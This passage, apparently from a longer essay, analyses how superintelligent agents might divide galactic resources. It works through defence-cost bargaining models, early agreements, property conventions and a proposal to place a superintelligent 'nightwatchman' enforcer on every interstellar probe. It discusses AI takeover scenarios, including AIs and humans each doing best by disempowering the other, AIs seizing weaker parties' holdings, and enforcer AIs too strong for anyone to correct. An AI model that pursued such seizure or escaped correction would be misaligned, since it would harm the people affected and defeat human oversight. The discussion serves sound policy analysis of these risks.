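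(√V − √(βd))²

If β is 1 and the guard is 5 units, the rival would spend 10.8 units on an attack, win 68 per cent of the time and gain 23.4 units on average. The holder would lose 68.4 units on average, assuming a failed attack does no damage. Both would therefore prefer any transfer between 23.4 and 68.4 units to war. If β is 10, the rival cannot profit from attacking the same guard, so the holder need not concede anything.

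The holder can take the bargain into account when choosing how much to guard, since each extra unit of guard reduces the transfer the rival can insist on. If the rival settles for the least it would accept, the smallest possible total of guard and transfer is V/(1 + β).

| Cost ratio β | Guard needed with no payment | Cheapest combination | Payment included in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 25 | 12.5 |
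| 3 | 16.7 | 12.5 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 5 | 4.5 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.495 | 0.005 |

At β = 1, bargaining halves what the holder has to give up. At β = 10, it saves less than half a unit, so the holder might as well build the full guard and avoid negotiating. Cheap defence therefore protects the first holder in bargaining as well as in war.

The holder saves less when it has more rivals. If it had to make separate transfers to four rivals at β = 1, the smallest sufficient combination of guard and transfers would rise to 40 units, 32 of them guard. The transfers would also have to come in instalments that stopped if the recipient attacked, for the same reason that a gift may fail to prevent a preventive attack. A rival that bargained well could get much more than the minimum, at least until the holder built a stronger guard.

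A rival that can only destroy would be worse off if it fought, so it cannot base a demand for resources on what it would gain from war. But the holder still stands to lose 20 units of swarms. The holder may hand over anything from nothing to 20 units, depending on which side can convince the other that it will not back down.

### Agreements made before anyone leads

Bargaining over existing holdings favours whoever is already strong. Forethought discusses agreements that rivals could make before they know who will end up ahead. In its example, the United States and China each control 10 units of resources and have an even chance of gaining a decisive advantage. The winner would get 10,000 units and the loser 1. They could instead agree to take 5,000 each.

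How attractive this is depends on how much each side values extra resources. Forethought assumes that each side's satisfaction rises with the logarithm of what it holds, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. The gamble is then worth no more to either side than a guaranteed 100 units, a fiftieth of what the agreement offers.

For a superintelligence that values every unit equally, the gamble is worth 5,000.5 units, slightly more than the agreement. It would have a reason to agree only if the contest wasted resources. If the contest destroyed half of the winner's 10,000 units, for instance, the gamble would be worth only about 2,500. The case for early agreements is therefore much stronger for human governments than for such a superintelligence.

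Even cautious parties have less room to bargain as one pulls ahead. With Forethought's numbers, both sides prefer an even split only while each has between about an 8 and a 92 per cent chance of winning. A leader with a 99 per cent chance would want at least 9,120 of the 10,000 units. The other side should accept almost any offer, since its 1 per cent chance of winning is worth only about 1.1 units to it.

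The leader also has more reason to break the agreement as its lead grows, and there is no higher authority to stop it. Forethought considers several ways to hold it to its word:

- The two sides could expand in step and punish small violations. Each would need to see what the other was building, care enough about future cooperation, and be sure that no single violation could be decisive.
- Each could install a system in its own territory that would damage its own side if it cheated.
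- They could jointly build an impartial military force, run by AI, with the job of enforcing the agreement.
- They could merge some of their functions so that neither could do without the other, as the members of the European Union did with trade policy.

A more modest agreement might cover only the next 20 years, but both sides might then race for a stronger position before it expired. Forethought is unsure whether any of this would work when the stakes are so high, but is more hopeful than not. It also worries about binding people to bargains they made before they had time to think.

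The first method deters attack by threatening retaliation rather than by making conquest take more resources than it gains, and strong defences can weaken that threat. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences against nuclear weapons so that each side would stay vulnerable to the other. In space, cheap defence would protect each party's agreed share once the party had settled it. But it would equally protect any stars a party had seized beyond its share, because removing that party would take more resources than the stars were worth. Agreements on shares would therefore need enforcement before or during settlement.

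### Respecting property for fear of being next

Agents might leave one another's holdings alone even without a treaty or a strong guard. Guive Assadi (2026), in *The case for AI property rights*, asks why the other 49 American states do not seize the wealth of Alaska, which is worth roughly a trillion dollars. They could change the law, and they would easily win a war. Assadi's main answer is that nobody's property would then be safe. Each state would fear being next, and people would stop working and investing. He gives the example of Soviet Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the government took over industry without compensation, requisitioned crops and banned private trade. The economy collapsed, and Lenin soon retreated from these policies.

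On this view, respect for property is a convention that each agent follows because the others do, even if it cares nothing for their welfare and could easily rob some of them. Assadi is mainly concerned with whether AIs would rob humans, and thinks they would be less likely to if they owned property under the same laws. Similarly, Goldstein and Salib argue in *AI rights for human safety* that humans and AIs will by default each do best by disempowering the other, and that giving AIs the right to make contracts and own property would let the two sides build up cooperation through many small trades.

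The same reasoning could apply among superintelligences, and a convention would then protect holdings in place of a guard. It would be most useful where defence takes many resources, because at a β of 100 everyone is safe anyway. In the galaxy with five holders, if β is 1, the holder with 60 units can beat the other four together, so it has no reason to fear being attacked next. The small holders do have reason to fear this, which would discourage them from attacking one another but would not stop the largest holder from attacking them.

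The prospect of losing trade might still restrain the large holder. Suppose it could gain 4 units by robbing one neighbour, but the other three would then refuse to trade with it. Suppose also that it is patient enough to value a permanent income at 100 times the yearly amount. If trade with those three brings in 0.1 units a year, it would lose 10 units by attacking and should leave the neighbour alone. If the trade brings in only 0.01 units a year, it would lose 1 unit and should attack. Trade between stars may well be small, because goods take a great deal of energy to move and a buyer who has received a design can keep copying it without going back to the seller.

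Assadi accepts that the convention would not restrain a single dominant agent, or a group that could coordinate perfectly. He thinks both are unlikely, and gives a 5 to 10 per cent chance that AI improving its own software will cause an explosive rise in capability. MacAskill expects one country or alliance to pull far ahead of everyone else, so he would presumably trust the convention less.

In one of Assadi's historical cases, Andrew Jackson's government expelled the Cherokees in breach of treaties. Other tribes became less willing to negotiate as a result, and the Americans lost more in the wars that followed. In another, Europeans in Tasmania took everything from a people with far simpler technology and apparently suffered no such consequences. Assadi concludes that total seizure is most likely when a very powerful and clearly separate society suddenly meets a weaker one. Two civilisations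 from different galaxies would be as separate as any societies could be, so their safety would depend on how equal they were in power.

*Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) gives other reasons why a much stronger agent might hold back. If its victims can flee to a competitor, it has to treat them well enough to keep them. If they cannot flee but the agent is patient, it gains more by taxing them than by ruining them, because they will produce more for it to take later. Even an agent with no long-term interest in them might have to pay in advance for goods they have not made yet. In Thompson's model, the worst outcome occurs only if the weak can neither punish the strong agent nor leave, and the strong agent does not care about the future.

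These reasons apply only if the weak produce something that the strong agent could not produce without them. That may be true of human workers at first, but a star gives off the same energy whoever owns it. A superintelligence that could run its neighbour's stars as well as the neighbour could would get more by taking them than by taxing them, unless war would destroy too much. Taxation is also worse for a small holder than secure possession, because a holder that hands over half its output every year keeps its stars but gets only half the benefit of them.

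### An enforcer on every probe

A central government could not protect property across a galaxy because its messages would take too long to arrive. Forethought cites an observation that empires held together with message delays of up to about three months, the time a ship took to sail from England to Australia. Between galaxies, punishment would come millions of years late. The "nightwatchman" proposal of August 2026 would therefore put a separate enforcer in every settled system. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's term for a state whose only role is to protect people and their property.

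The basic idea appears in the space governance supplement to *AI 2040*, a scenario by a research group called the AI Futures Project. The supplement suggests it as a way to stop colonies from seizing resources that belong to others. Forethought develops it as follows:

1. Before anyone settles other star systems, people agree on a short list of rules. The enforcers would protect property, prevent anyone from destroying the universe, and prevent suffering on an astronomical scale. Departures might have to wait until this is done, and perhaps until technology is close to its limits.
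2. Every probe that leaves the solar system carries a superintelligence whose job is to enforce the rules. Slow probes, and those that cannot replicate, could be exempt.
3. When the probe arrives, the enforcer makes sure that it stays stronger than anyone else in the system. It watches the growth of industry and checks that any new superintelligence either shares its aims or is unable to interfere with it.
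4. No probe may leave the new system without a copy of the enforcer. The enforcer also stops probes that break any rules against wasteful racing.
5. The enforcer inspects how people use computers and other resources, and blocks whatever the rules forbid. It otherwise leaves them to govern themselves.
6. People in different systems can ask their enforcers to monitor a contract, which would make long-distance trade much safer. The enforcers might also collect taxes for shared projects.
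7. Legitimate authorities send updates, for instance after a vote or when somebody discovers a new way to destroy the universe. As space expands, some settlements will eventually be too far away to receive them.

This would replace deterrence. A holder would be safe because its neighbours' enforcers would stop any attack before it left, whatever β was and however much its neighbours hated it. This would work even against an agent with no interest in surviving, which neither a guard nor retaliation can deter. Scientific American's *How to Avoid a Cosmic Catastrophe* proposes an interstellar treaty against building certain extremely powerful particle colliders, but a treaty alone would depend on everyone's goodwill.

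How closely the enforcer would have to watch people depends on what equipment it takes to trigger vacuum decay. If it takes an accelerator many times longer than the distance to the Moon, the enforcer only needs to inspect very large construction projects, but if it can be done in a small laboratory, the enforcer would have to inspect every laboratory.

Forethought lists several drawbacks. The rules might be bad, and they would be very hard to change. Rules that were too broad could prevent moral and social progress, while someone would find a way around rules that were too narrow or too easy to alter. The enforcers could also share a flaw that nobody could correct, because they would be stronger than everyone else. Some people would see so much surveillance as a loss of freedom or privacy, even if it never affected them. The enforcers could switch themselves off once distant regions could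 no longer affect one another, but then nobody would be left to prevent mass suffering within each region.

Forethought says it would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees that the enforcers would stick to their narrow task. It wants the expected number of failures, across all civilisations and the whole future, to be well below one. With billions of galaxies and millions of star systems in each, the chance of failure in any one system would have to be far less than one in 10¹⁵. A commenter on the proposal would rather increase everyone's resources about tenfold at a time, and see what goes wrong at each step, before leaving the solar system.

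Like cheap defence, a perfect enforcer would make the first division of resources permanent, but it would do so by law. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* objects that in the *AI 2040* scenario, permanent rights to the resources of space reflect how wealth was distributed before advanced AI. Cheap defence would leave no authority to appeal to, whereas with enforcers someone has to choose the division and justify it.

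The plan also has to begin before the race to claim the stars does. Forethought warns that a rogue colony might outrun or overpower an enforcer sent after it. Rivals who distrust one another would have to agree on the design while each was tempted to leave early, unless one of them was already strong enough to impose it. A first grabber that left before the agreement, or that came from an alien civilisation, would carry no enforcer at all. Enforcers elsewhere could help defend their own systems against it, but if defence took few resources, removing it from the stars it already held would take far more resources than those stars could provide.
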